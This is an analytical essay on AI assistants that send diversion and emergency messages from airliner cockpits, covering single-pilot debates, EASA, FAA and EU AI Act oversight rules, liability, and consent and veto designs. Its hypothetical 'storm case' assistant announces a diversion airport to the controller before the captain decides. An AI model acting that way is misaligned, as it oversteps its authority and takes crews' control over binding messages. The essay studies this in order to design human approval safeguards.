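Manufacturers argue that better automation has made aircraft more resilient and pilots' tasks easier, so a specially designed aircraft could make up for the absent pilot in cruise. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, which set out the agency's rulemaking plans before the study ended, required such aircraft to detect incapacitation, manage failures and reduce workload. Two pilots could then fly some long routes that now need three or four. DARWIN's partners also cite growing traffic and an expected shortage of pilots. Their leaflet, *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload and Increasing collaboratioN*, shows a path from small aircraft to large ones by 2040.

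The financial case is unclear. Rutten and colleagues found that airlines would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. They expected no economic benefit unless regulators also extended the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

Pilots' unions believe the idea is meant to extend working hours. The European Cockpit Association writes that it aims to stretch flight time limits by prolonging rest on board. The association's technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, called the push "commercially driven" in remarks reported by African Pilot, and said new cockpit technology should complement a crew of several people. American and Canadian pilots take the same position. Jason Ambrosi, re-elected in 2026 as president of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), plans to keep opposing single-pilot airline flights, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews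 Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*.

The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign on 6 December 2026, bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, said that "one pilot means no backup". The federation accepts AI that supports two pilots but not AI that replaces one of them. Unions have jobs to protect, but the study for EASA supports their main technical points, on incapacitation and on pilots checking each other's work.

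AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) linked EASA's pause in its single-pilot work to strong union opposition, and reported that Airbus would probably continue its research. EASA gives the study's findings as the reason for the pause. It now wants manufacturers to prove a "smart cockpit", which monitors pilots for alertness and incapacitation, on two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot.

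This order is sensible because a second pilot can confirm or contradict every alarm. It would quickly show how often a monitor mistakes a healthy pilot for a sick one and how well it detects fatigue. Learning about sudden illness would be slow, because at 0.45 cases per million flight hours, airlines would need to fly about 22 million hours with the monitor to see ten cases.

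## What aviation rules require

A manufacturer would have to satisfy a cockpit design rule that regulators wrote with autopilots in mind before it could install an escalation ladder like that one, or the assistant from the storm case, in an airliner. Newer texts deal with AI directly, but almost none of them are binding on manufacturers yet.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|
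| Cockpit design rule 25.1302 | In force in the US and Europe | Equipment that crews of large aeroplanes use |
| EU AI Act | In force, but reaches airliners only through aviation rules | AI in many sectors |
| EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Level 1 and 2 AI across aviation |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Planned | The same requirements, fitted into the rules for each part of aviation |
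| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Final, non-binding guidance | Level 1 and 2 machine learning |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds Level 3 and other kinds of AI |
| FAA AI roadmap | Plan, non-binding | How the FAA intends to assess the safety of AI |

### The cockpit design rule

The rule is numbered 25.1302 in both the US and Europe. It grew out of a study of cockpit automation that the FAA began after the 1994 crash at Nagoya, where the pilots never worked out what the autopilot was doing. EASA adopted its version in 2007 and the FAA followed in 2013. The FAA's version is a federal regulation, while EASA's is a certification specification, which is not formally law but binds a manufacturer once EASA includes it in the requirements for a particular aircraft type.

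Manufacturers have to show that trained crews can safely do their work with the equipment. Four of the rule's demands bear on outgoing messages:

- The crew must get the information it needs for its tasks.
- Controls and displays must make the crew aware of the effects of its own actions, if safe operation depends on that.
- The equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task".
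- As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that pilots can be expected to make with it.

The second requirement would protect a pilot who taps airport A to read about it and unknowingly notifies the controller. It would not cover messages the software sends by itself, because no crew action causes them.

The third requirement is that operationally relevant behaviour be predictable and allow the crew to intervene. A radio message should count as such behaviour, since the controller may reply with a clearance that the crew has to follow or refuse. "Predictable" would then mean that a pilot could say beforehand which events make the assistant transmit, and what it will transmit. Intervention is harder to provide for, because nobody can recall a message that the controller has already heard. On a strict reading, the crew must be able to stop a message before it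 is sent, either by withholding consent or by vetoing it within a set time. A manufacturer could argue that it is enough for the pilot to be able to call the controller and correct the message. The rule's wording doesn't make clear which reading is right, and I know of no certification decision that does.

It would have been hard to argue that Autoland's radio lock was predictable, since the King Air's crew learned about it from another pilot on the emergency frequency. But 25.1302 covers only equipment installed in large aeroplanes. The King Air 200 is certified under different rules, and an assistant on a tablet that pilots carry aboard would fall under the rules for electronic flight bags.

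The fourth requirement covers pilots' mistakes, such as the accidental hijack code at Schiphol. The American version excludes errors caused by malice, recklessness or duress, and the European version assumes that the crew is acting in good faith. Equipment faults fall under a separate rule, 25.1309, which limits how often a failure may occur based on how serious it is.

Neither rule covers the storm case. When the assistant announces "Diverting to A" while the captain leans towards B, no pilot has made an error, no component has failed, and the software has done what its designers intended.

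### EASA's proposals

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 contains general specifications for "AI trustworthiness", covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments in September 2026. EASA does not appear to have adopted it since.

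In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority and bases the evidence required on their possible effect on safety. The proposal bars safety-related systems that keep learning in service, and initially limits how safety-critical an AI system may be. That limit might rule out assistants that can send emergency messages such as a Mayday, because EASA already classes a false automatic distress activation as a major failure.

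EASA says that users must understand a system's limitations and be able to "safely intervene when necessary". This draws on Issue 02 of the concept paper, which *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, names as its basis. EASA describes a Level 2A system as following a "predefined task allocation pattern" and giving the user "informative feedback" on its decisions and actions. At Level 2B, the user and the system can redistribute tasks as the situation changes. Issue 02 also calls for a system to ask the user for a cross-check when procedures require someone to validate its decision.

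An assistant that told the controller about airport A and then told the crew would fit the description of Level 2A, because feedback on an action can arrive after the action. This provision therefore secures awareness but not consent. The cross-check comes closer to consent, but it applies only where a procedure already calls for validation, so whoever writes the procedures decides whether the captain is asked. When task allocation changes, a captain who was handling the radio a minute earlier may not realise that the assistant has taken it over.

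According to mefby, the draft of Issue 03 would go further by adding two kinds of oversight for Level 3: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. If delegated oversight were applied to messages, one program would check what another tells the controller. The checking program might catch a wrong fuel figure, but it could not determine which airport the captain prefers.

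The second proposal matters more for diversions than the first because it will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. The terms of reference list the rules for air operations, pilot licensing and air traffic services among those EASA intends to amend. A requirement about who may announce a diversion would fit naturally into the air operations rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, and as of September it had not yet appeared.

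Manufacturers don't have to wait for either proposal, because EASA can write special conditions for a design that its existing specifications don't adequately cover. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes how it has based such conditions on its concept papers in certification projects. A special condition binds the applicant even when it is based on a non-binding concept paper. The first enforceable rule on automatic diversion messages could therefore be a special condition for one aircraft design.

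### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal side of human oversight, Article 14 requires overseers to know what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, read its output correctly, and be able to set that output aside or shut the system down. The paper notes that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system but does not require one to be present.

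If a captain pressed "stop" one second after the assistant told the controller about airport A, the system would stop, but the controller would still be clearing a path to A. The list of powers in Article 14 doesn't mention approval before an action, though a regulator could reasonably argue that oversight that comes too late is not effective.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that for AI agents, which carry out actions themselves, the right form of oversight must be decided for each action as it arises. It finds that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents while they run can do this. Cockpit messages are an easier case because an assistant could work from a short list of message types whose consequences regulators already know.

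The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, don't apply directly to airliners, because its list of product laws includes the EU's basic aviation regulation only for drones. Instead, Article 108 amends the aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that instruction.

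Article 108 originally required the Commission to consider human oversight when writing rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this requirement to several other areas, including air operations and aerodromes. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, so the requirement now covers rules on airlines' use of AI as well as rules on the equipment.

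The same law postponed the duties for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Aviation has no equivalent date. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says that the laws for aviation and similar sectors will incorporate the requirements "in due course", whereas the omnibus orders the Commission to have machinery rules in place by August 2028.

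A second recital could exempt some assistants entirely. Under it, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience have none. A company could try to describe its assistant as a way of sparing pilots some radio work. That would be hard to defend for software that rules out airports whose runways are too short, but a separate program that only sends the messages might fit the description, even though it would need oversight most.

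### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for the agency and the industry but creates no requirements. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and to work within the existing certification system. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA does not appear to have turned the roadmap into binding rules since, so an American applicant works under 25.1302, 25.1309 and any special conditions the FAA writes for the project.

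One principle is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA prefers to treat it as a tool for which people are responsible, whereas EASA's Level 2B describes something close to a colleague. If the assistant is a tool, regulators will ask which person used it to send "Diverting to A". If it is a teammate with partial authority, they may accept that the assistant sent the message, but they then have to explain who is responsible for a teammate that can't hold a licence or pay damages.

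### Who answers for a wrong message

American and international rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, which on a plain reading includes what the aircraft's equipment transmits. Some penalties, however, depend on what the pilot knew. American communications law, for example, forbids anyone to "knowingly" transmit a false distress signal. A captain whose AI assistant sent a mistaken Mayday without telling the crew would not have broken that law. A captain who had approved the message on a crowded screen would find it harder to claim ignorance, although both might have understood equally little about what was sent.

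Passengers would normally claim against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, an airline is liable for damage caused by delay unless it proves that it took all reasonable measures to avoid the damage. An airline that had switched on automatic announcements would have to explain why that was reasonable. It could then try to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

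Manufacturers are liable for defective designs, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that this can include automation the crew knew too little about. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages to the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. The directive covers death, injury and some property damage, but not purely financial losses. Most wrong diversion messages would cause only financial losses, such as those from a wasted emergency response, missed connections or an aircraft in the wrong city.

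The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove what an AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor. According to the paper, if anything settles whether a human fallback is real, it will probably be contracts. For a diversion assistant, the contract between airline and manufacturer may do more than any aviation rule to determine who pays for a wrong message.

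Blame doesn't always follow legal liability. Barry Kirwan, a safety researcher at EUROCONTROL, notes that pilots could be blamed both for following AI advice that turns out to be wrong and for ignoring advice that turns out to be right. The HARVIS trials suggest the second situation could be common, because most of the pilots whose choices after the engine failure were described did not choose the top-ranked airport, usually for sensible reasons. After an accident, a recording of the rejected recommendation would look damning. If an assistant sends messages by itself, the captain could also be blamed for failing to notice and stop one.

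EU law on reporting safety incidents gives staff some protection through "just culture", the principle that they should not be punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training. This protection doesn't cover gross negligence, and the law leaves open whether a reasonable pilot should have trusted the software.

The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and keep ultimate responsibility. It warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This position is consistent because it keeps responsibility and control with the same people, but it is weak when the pilots are incapacitated and cannot use their authority. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision or action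 under advanced automation. EASA does not answer that question in the paper, but says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### The missing rule

None of the AI texts specifically covers messages that an assistant sends to a third party without the crew's approval. They regulate the relationship between a system and its user. The controller who receives the message and the airport that calls out its fire crews are not users in this sense, and they can't override an assistant on someone else's aircraft. EASA's auto-taxi example comes closest. In it, EASA acknowledges that a readback goes out without human approval, but treats this as a question of classification.

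Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Even if it covered a cockpit assistant, the controller would learn only that the voice was artificial, not whether the captain had chosen airport A.

Older rules regulate particular automatic messages. The rules for distress tracking, for instance, specify what triggers the transmission, what it contains and who can end it. Regulators set these details one message type at a time, and none has done so for messages about a diversion.

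The closest thing to a consent rule is ICAO's datalink guidance, which advises each pilot to review a CPDLC message individually before one of them sends it. The guidance was written for messages that pilots compose, so it doesn't forbid software to send one. But an airline that let an assistant announce diversions by datalink would give up the two-person check it asks of its crews for every other message to a controller.

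## How to design the step from recommendation to message

Because no rule covers messages about a diversion, manufacturers have to design the step from recommendation to message themselves. In the storm case, the hypothetical assistant goes wrong because it goes straight from ranking airport A to telling the controller about it. A safer design waits for the captain's decision before contacting the controller, then shows the crew the progress of every message.

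### From option to correction

Suppose the captain chooses B in minute 8, two minutes before it goes out of reach. The table shows the seven states one message passes through.

| State | What the crew sees | What people outside know | What the crew can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | A and B, ranked, with the reasons | Nothing about a choice | Everything |
| Crew decision (minute 8) | "Captain has chosen B" | Nothing about a choice | Everything, by choosing again |
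| Drafted message | The exact words, the recipients, and anything else that sending will set off | Nothing about a choice | Everything, by editing or deleting the draft |
| Approval | Which pilot approved, and a five-second countdown | Nothing about a choice | Everything, until the countdown ends |
| Sending | The time sent, and "no reply yet" | Possibly the whole message | Only the consequences, with a correction |
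| Confirmation of receipt | Who has answered, and what they understood | The aircraft is going to B | Plans on the ground, at a rising cost |
| Correction | Who has acknowledged the correction and who hasn't | A mixture of old and new plans | The new plan, but not the time people spent on the old one |

Choosing an airport and sending a message about it should take separate presses with different labels, so that a pilot can tap an airport to read about it without contacting anyone. The draft message also has to list side effects, such as the position reports that follow a datalink Mayday, because the pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment were worst at noticing when automation did more than they expected.

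The five-second countdown is meant to catch accidental presses. It is far shorter than the delay on older distress beacons, but it would still catch some of them and would delay the message only slightly.

If the captain changes the decision, the system should delete any unsent draft. A draft should also expire after a couple of minutes, because its fuel figure will be out of date and a pilot could approve it by accident.

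NASA research on separated crews shows why all these states need to be visible. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes an experiment in which ten two-pilot crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. When apart, the pilots were less sure who had control of the aircraft, whether the other was entering an altitude, and whether an entry was complete. Pilots who sit together settle much of this with a glance or a nod, which software can't do. In a second experiment, with 18 crews, pilots shared more information relevant to the decision when they had screen indicators showing who was responsible for what.

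The list of messages could go on a "teaming display", which shows the pending tasks and whether a person or the assistance system should handle each one. DLR (2025) tested such a display with 19 commercial pilots. Each message could take up one line that includes its current state.

"Sent" and "received" need to be separate states because a datalink message can reach the controller's equipment before anyone reads it, and the emergency messages get no datalink reply. The status line should stay at "no reply yet" until a controller answers by text or voice. If nobody has answered after a minute or so, the assistant should prompt a pilot to call, without talking over radio conversations. Battiste and colleagues found that an early voice system spoke over both the ground operator and the pilot.

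### Which messages need approval

How much approval a message needs depends mostly on what the recipient will do in response. Most messages a diversion assistant might send fall into five classes.

| Message | What happens if it is wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up public data, such as a weather report | Nobody acts on it | Standing permission |
| Provisional enquiry to an airport | Staff spend a few minutes on it, or mistake it for a plan | Standing permission, once a pilot has said that a diversion is possible |
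| Notice to the airline | Staff start moving crews, coaches and fuel | Veto window, after the captain has chosen |
| Request to a controller | The controller rearranges traffic, and the crew gets a clearance it doesn't want | Consent |
| Emergency declaration | Fire crews turn out, and other aircraft wait or divert | Consent while a pilot is responding |

The assistant can look up data, such as weather, without the crew's approval. These requests commit nobody to anything, and asking each time would teach the crew to press "approve" without reading. The assistant should still log the requests.

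A provisional enquiry asks whether an airport could take the flight. It would have helped in the Hamburg experiment, because Hanover could have replied that it was running out of room. Airport staff may mistake the question for an announcement that the flight is coming. Sending the same question to A and B at the same time reduces this risk, because neither airport can infer that the captain prefers it.

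The airline notice is harder to decide. Battiste and colleagues write that the captain and the dispatcher must both consent to any deviation from the flight plan, which goes further than the US rules, since those let the captain act alone in an emergency. But in an ordinary weather diversion, the dispatcher shares responsibility and may know something the crew doesn't. If the notice goes out a minute after the captain chooses B, the dispatcher has time to object before the aircraft has flown far. The veto window is tolerable here because the message only repeats a decision the captain has just made, and the airline can reverse most of its early arrangements with a few phone calls.

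Requests to controllers need consent because the crew has to fly whatever clearance comes back. Where time allows, both pilots should read the message, as ICAO advises for other datalink messages to controllers. An emergency declaration also needs consent if a pilot is able to give it. If no pilot responds, the system follows the escalation ladder and reports that no one responded.

### What each arrangement costs

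A simple model makes the reasons for these choices explicit. Let p be the chance that a message is wrong and C the harm it does if it goes out. Each minute of delay costs k. With a veto window of T minutes, the crew catches a share v of the wrong messages. With consent, the crew catches a share a, takes t minutes to answer, and pays w for the interruption. The expected costs are:

- Automatic sending: p × C
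- Veto window: p × (1 − v) × C + k × T
- Consent: p × (1 − a) × C + k × t + w

The two messages below come from the storm case. One is a question to airport A about whether it has room. The other is a Mayday for fuel, which the assistant proposes when it calculates that the aircraft will land with less than its reserve fuel. The numbers are illustrative. One point is the burden of taking up a minute of a pilot's attention on a quiet day, and the interruption counts as a full point because attention is scarce.

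| | Airport enquiry | Emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the message is wrong (p) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harm if wrong (C) | 5 | 400 |
| Cost per minute of delay (k) | 0.2 | 10 |
| Share caught by veto (v) and by consent (a) | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Veto window (T) and time to answer (t) | 1 min and 0.5 min | 1 min and 0.5 min |
| Interruption (w) | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic sending | 0.1 × 5 = **0.5** | 0.1 × 400 = 40 |
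| Veto window | 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 400 + 10 × 1 = 42 |
| Consent | 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.35 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 + 10 × 0.5 + 1 = **26** |

For the enquiry, asking the crew loses more points than it saves by preventing mistakes. For the Mayday, asking for consent clearly loses the fewest points. The veto window does worst there, because the minute's wait loses 10 points and the few vetoes save only 8.

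Asking for consent is better than sending automatically when p × a × C is greater than k × t + w, that is, when the crew prevents more harm than asking causes. For the Mayday, the crew would have to catch more than 15 percent of the wrong messages. Skitka's students resisted about 35 percent of wrong instructions, so a reasonably attentive crew should manage that. A crew that approves out of habit might not, and then the button would delay the message and prevent almost no harm.

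Slow answers can also cancel the benefit of asking for consent. If the crew catches half the errors, asking before sending a Mayday stops being worthwhile once an answer takes longer than 1.9 minutes. An unconscious pilot can't answer, so the harm from waiting keeps growing until some other arrangement replaces consent.

The model makes the veto window look better than it is, because it leaves out the attention a pilot needs to notice a countdown. It also assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm. In the storm case, waiting does little harm until minute 10, when B drops out of reach and the harm becomes large. Finally, the model treats each message separately, although false alarms make recipients slower to believe the next one.

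By the same arithmetic, the timing of a message can matter more than the button. After the engine failure, a message naming the top-ranked airport would have been wrong for at least five of the eight HARVIS pilots. The next table therefore sets p to 0.6 before the captain's choice and 0.05 after it, with C at 100 and k at 1.

| Message naming the diversion airport | Minute 6, before the captain chooses | Minute 8, after the captain chooses |
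|---|---|---|
| Automatic sending | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.05 × 100 + 1 × 2 = 7 |
| Consent | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 = 31.5 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 + 1 × 2.5 + 1 = 6 |

Waiting two minutes for the captain's decision saves 53 points, and asking for approval of the premature message saves 28.5. Once the captain has chosen, asking for approval saves only one more point. A manufacturer with time to get only one thing right should make sure the software never names an airport before the captain has chosen it.

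### Plays and working agreements

Standing permission needs a form that pilots can remember and use quickly. *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes one based on team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know their parts and work out the details. The paper applies this to planning missions for uncrewed aircraft. The person and the software share a model of tasks and subtasks, so the person can hand over a whole task or specify parts of it.

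Miller's *Delegation Architectures* reports that an operator could produce a workable attack plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility and the authority that goes with it, and has to know what the subordinate can and can't do. Delegating defines what Miller calls a "window of control authority", which may still require the subordinate to check in before particular actions.

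Miller lists five ways to delegate. The examples here apply them to messages.

| Way of delegating | Example for the storm case | What Miller expects of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | Have a gate and fuel ready when we land | Achieve it by any means, or report that it can't |
| Give a plan | Tell the airline, then ask about gates, then ask about coaches | Follow the plan, or report that it can't |
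| Forbid something | Name no airport to a controller before the captain has chosen | Avoid it if possible, and report if not |
| Require something | Put the remaining fuel in every message to the airline | Do it if possible, and report if not |
| State priorities | A late message to the airline is better than a wrong one | Act in line with the priorities |

The goal in the first row is too loose for outgoing messages, since "any means" could include calling people the captain would rather not involve yet. The third row is too lenient for messages, because a ban on sending one can be absolute. An uncrewed aircraft may be unable to avoid a forbidden valley, but software can always refrain from transmitting.

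NASA built plays for diversions, and the ground station that Battiste and colleagues describe had 13 of them for different kinds of trouble. Calling a play started the airport search with weights suited to the problem and opened a checklist that showed the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The automation could take on tasks by prior agreement, but only a person could carry out the final action.

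Twelve airline pilots later tried two versions of these tools on a tablet in a simulator. Both versions had plays, but only one showed the reasoning behind its recommendations and offered adjustable weights and an electronic checklist. The pilots significantly preferred that version. Their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ between the two, but the paper's summary reports that the tools reduced workload. In a study by Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa, 20 pilots evaluated a play interface for flying alone and preferred it for working with the software. Neither study shows how often a permission given in advance leads to a wrong message.

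A working agreement is a broader arrangement. rmednitzer, who writes about AI governance on a personal site, credits Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2017. It sets out beforehand who does which task, when a task changes hands, and when the person can override the system. For a long flight, a crew might agree to the following:

- The assistant may look up weather and runway reports at any time.
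- Once a pilot calls the "weather diversion" play, it may ask up to three airports whether they have room.
- It names a chosen airport to nobody until the captain has chosen one.
- Either pilot can withdraw every permission with one press.
- The permissions lapse when a relief pilot takes over, unless that pilot accepts them.

The second item ties the permission to an act in flight, so the crew is more likely to remember it. When a pilot calls the play, the screen can show in one line what the assistant may now send. The last item protects a relief pilot from messages that someone else approved.

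Sometimes no play will fit the situation well. A crew with a sick passenger and a closed destination would have to choose between two plays, and the one they pick might not cover the hospital or the fuel. The assistant should then go back to asking the crew about each message, because a permission written for one situation may not suit another.

### What the HAIKU questions add

The most detailed list of requirements for this kind of design comes from the HAIKU project, which also tested the COMBI assistant. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, although its counts for the individual areas add up to 167. It reports that 51 of the requirements also appear in EASA's guidance. According to the paper's preprint, HAIKU phrases the requirements as questions partly because nobody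 yet knows the best answers and partly because questions make designers think harder than instructions do.

Several of the published questions bear directly on outgoing messages. They are paraphrased on the left.

| HAIKU question | What it would mean for a diversion message |
|---|---|
| Does the human make the final call in a negotiation with the AI? | The captain's choice comes before the draft |
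| Does a decision reach the human early enough to weigh it? | The draft shows how long B stays within reach |
| Can the human ask how uncertain the information is? | The draft can show the range of likely fuel figures at landing |
| Are there enough displays that don't depend on the AI? | A pilot can check fuel on the aircraft's own gauge |
| Is the amount of communication with the AI acceptable? | The assistant limits how many approvals it requests at once |
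| Does each team member know how much authority the AI has? | Both pilots can see which permissions are in force |
| Do logs allow people to find out what went wrong? | The system records drafts, changes, approvals and replies |

The fourth question matters most for making approval meaningful. If the same wrong sensor reading feeds both the draft message and the screen the pilot uses to check it, the two will agree and the pilot will approve the message.

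HAIKU's researchers worked through the questions with three design teams, usually for a full day each. The questions raised 27 issues to reconsider or test in FOCUS, the assistant for startled pilots. The researchers report that in simulations of all three prototypes, users noticed the assistant's mistakes, which usually came from errors in its database. This seems more encouraging than Olson and Sarter's results, but the report gives no count of the errors users missed, and participants knew they were testing a prototype. Many warned that a single serious mistake in service would permanently destroy their trust in such a tool.

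HAIKU focuses on the team that uses the assistant, and none of the questions printed in the journal article covers how someone outside the cockpit will interpret a message. A list for outgoing messages would have to cover whether the recipient can tell that software sent the message, whether a pilot has decided anything, and how the recipient will find out if the message was wrong.

### Wording the message

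Most of these questions can be answered in the message itself. If a pilot has approved the text, the message should make that clear. Otherwise, it should begin by identifying the sender as automatic. It should give measurements as measurements, and label any inference or leave it out. The King Air's broadcast included "pilot incapacitation" without labeling it as an inference.

| Occasion | Possible wording |
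|---|---|
| Enquiry to A and B, minute 6 | "Automatic message, flight 123. Can you accept an A320 with 170 people in 20 to 40 minutes? No diversion airport chosen. Message 1, expires in 10 minutes." |
| Request to the controller, minute 8 | "Flight 123, approved by crew. Captain has chosen B. Request clearance to B. Fuel 62 minutes. Message 2." |
| Unresponsive pilot | "Automatic message, flight 123. No pilot response for 3 minutes. Cause unknown. Autopilot on, following cleared route. Message 3." |
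| Correction, minute 9 | "Flight 123, approved by crew. Cancel message 2. Not diverting to B. Captain has chosen A." |

The enquiry starts with a question and includes the sentence about the choice for readers who skim. After the expiry time, staff at A and B can disregard the flight if they have heard nothing more.

Pilots and recipients need different amounts of explanation. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports that pilots in DLR's four-year LOKI project, which included the diversion assistant IPAS, wanted enough context to understand why the system recommended something and where its limits lay. A controller has no use for the weights the system gives to crosswind and coach journeys. Whether the captain has decided matters far more, and the message can say that in four words.

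The existing datalink format doesn't have room for those words. The DIVERTING TO message can't mark a diversion as only possible, so an assistant should never use it for an enquiry. Until regulators add a suitable message, provisional questions are better sent to airport operations staff, through the airline or another ground service, than to the controller.

Once the captain has changed the decision, the crew should be able to send a correction with one press. The software has a record of who received message 2, so it can draft the cancellation for all of them on the same channels, and the crew only has to check it. The text should begin with the cancellation because a busy reader may read no further. Each recipient then has to acknowledge it, because a correction that reached the controller but not the airport would leave fire crews waiting beside the wrong runway.

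### When the recipient is software

So far, a person has read each message at the other end, but that is starting to change. Ryan (2026), in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, reports that the flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight has introduced its first AI agents for airlines, including Augmented Ops Control, which evaluates possible responses when something disrupts an aircraft or crew. People act on the agents' recommendations, but the company's chief executive says each airline can choose its own level of automation and add its own agents, so some airlines may eventually let an agent act.

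Controllers may use software assistants too. DLR's digital controller, DIRC, performs selected tasks by itself, under a division of work agreed with the human controller. In simulations, controllers paired with DIRC handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the sector's workload limit, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. If a cockpit assistant's message reached DIRC first, a human controller might see only the result.

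The HAIKU paper warns that when messages pass from one human to another through two AI systems, problems could go unchecked through layers of defence that people now treat as separate. In minute 6 of the storm case, for example, the assistant, which is free to name airports, tells the airline's agent that the flight is diverting to A. The agent books a gate, ground staff and coaches there. COMBI considers whether the airline has a handling contract at an airport, and an assistant could also consider arrangements already in place. It would then find A ready for the flight and B unprepared, because its own message led to the bookings at A.

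In the earlier ranking, with the higher weight on the coach journey, A scored −4 in minute 6 and B scored −6.5. If ready ground staff are worth one point, A's lead grows from 2.5 to 3.5. A gains that point only because the airline believed the assistant and got staff ready. The captain sees a stronger recommendation, and may also hear from the dispatcher that A is prepared, which sounds like a second opinion.

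Breaking the loop requires labelling each fact with its origin. If the booking at A is marked as a response to message 1 from flight 123, the assistant can leave it out of the ranking. Messages should also have a fixed field that marks the diversion as possible, chosen by the captain or cancelled, so that software can read the status without interpreting a sentence. An airline can then let its agent prepare options when the field is "possible", and move people and fuel only when it is "chosen".

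Corrections are harder because an airline agent that has booked coaches, told the caterers and reassigned a crew has passed the error on to people who never received the original message. Each system therefore has to record what it did in response to each message, undo those actions when the cancellation arrives, and report any it couldn't undo. Otherwise the crew's screen will show that everyone has acknowledged the correction while a coach is still on its way to A.

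Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when two companies' agents exchange messages. In SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), reviewers from the UK regulator found a liability gap even for a tool that only advises controllers, because nobody had settled how the developer, the air traffic service and the controller shared accountability. An exchange between agents would add at least two more parties. Airlines should agree with their suppliers beforehand whose log counts as the record.

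### Tests before use

The cost model depends on figures that nobody has measured for outgoing messages, above all p and a. A manufacturer can estimate p by running the assistant in the background on ordinary flights, drafting messages without sending them. Researchers then compare the drafts with what the crews told people. At the diversion rate estimated earlier, collecting 300 diversions would take about 120,000 flights. If all 300 drafts matched, the true error rate would probably be below 1 percent.

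Measuring a, the share of errors that crews catch, requires a simulator and deliberate mistakes. Each crew should see only one wrong draft among many correct ones, because a crew that has already caught errors will start looking for more. If 15 of 30 crews caught theirs, the true share would probably be between about 31 and 69 percent, well above the 15 percent that made consent worthwhile for the Mayday. If only six did, the range would be roughly 8 to 39 percent, and the test could not show whether the share exceeds 15 percent. Some errors should be in the text and others in the action the button triggers. The tests should use trained two-pilot crews at realistic workloads, and some should take place at the end of a long night flight.

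Approval rates alone won't show whether the crew knows what messages the AI has sent, so researchers can stop the simulation without warning and ask each pilot separately who has received a message, what it said and what the recipient will do next. They should repeat this after a standing permission has been in force for several hours.

Controllers, airport staff and dispatchers need their own trial, since the wording is for them. While doing other work, some would receive the provisional enquiry and others the announcement. If many of those who receive the enquiry start clearing a runway, the wording has failed, even if the engineers find it clear. The same people can take part in a correction drill, which measures the time from the captain's press until the last person or program stops acting on the old message.

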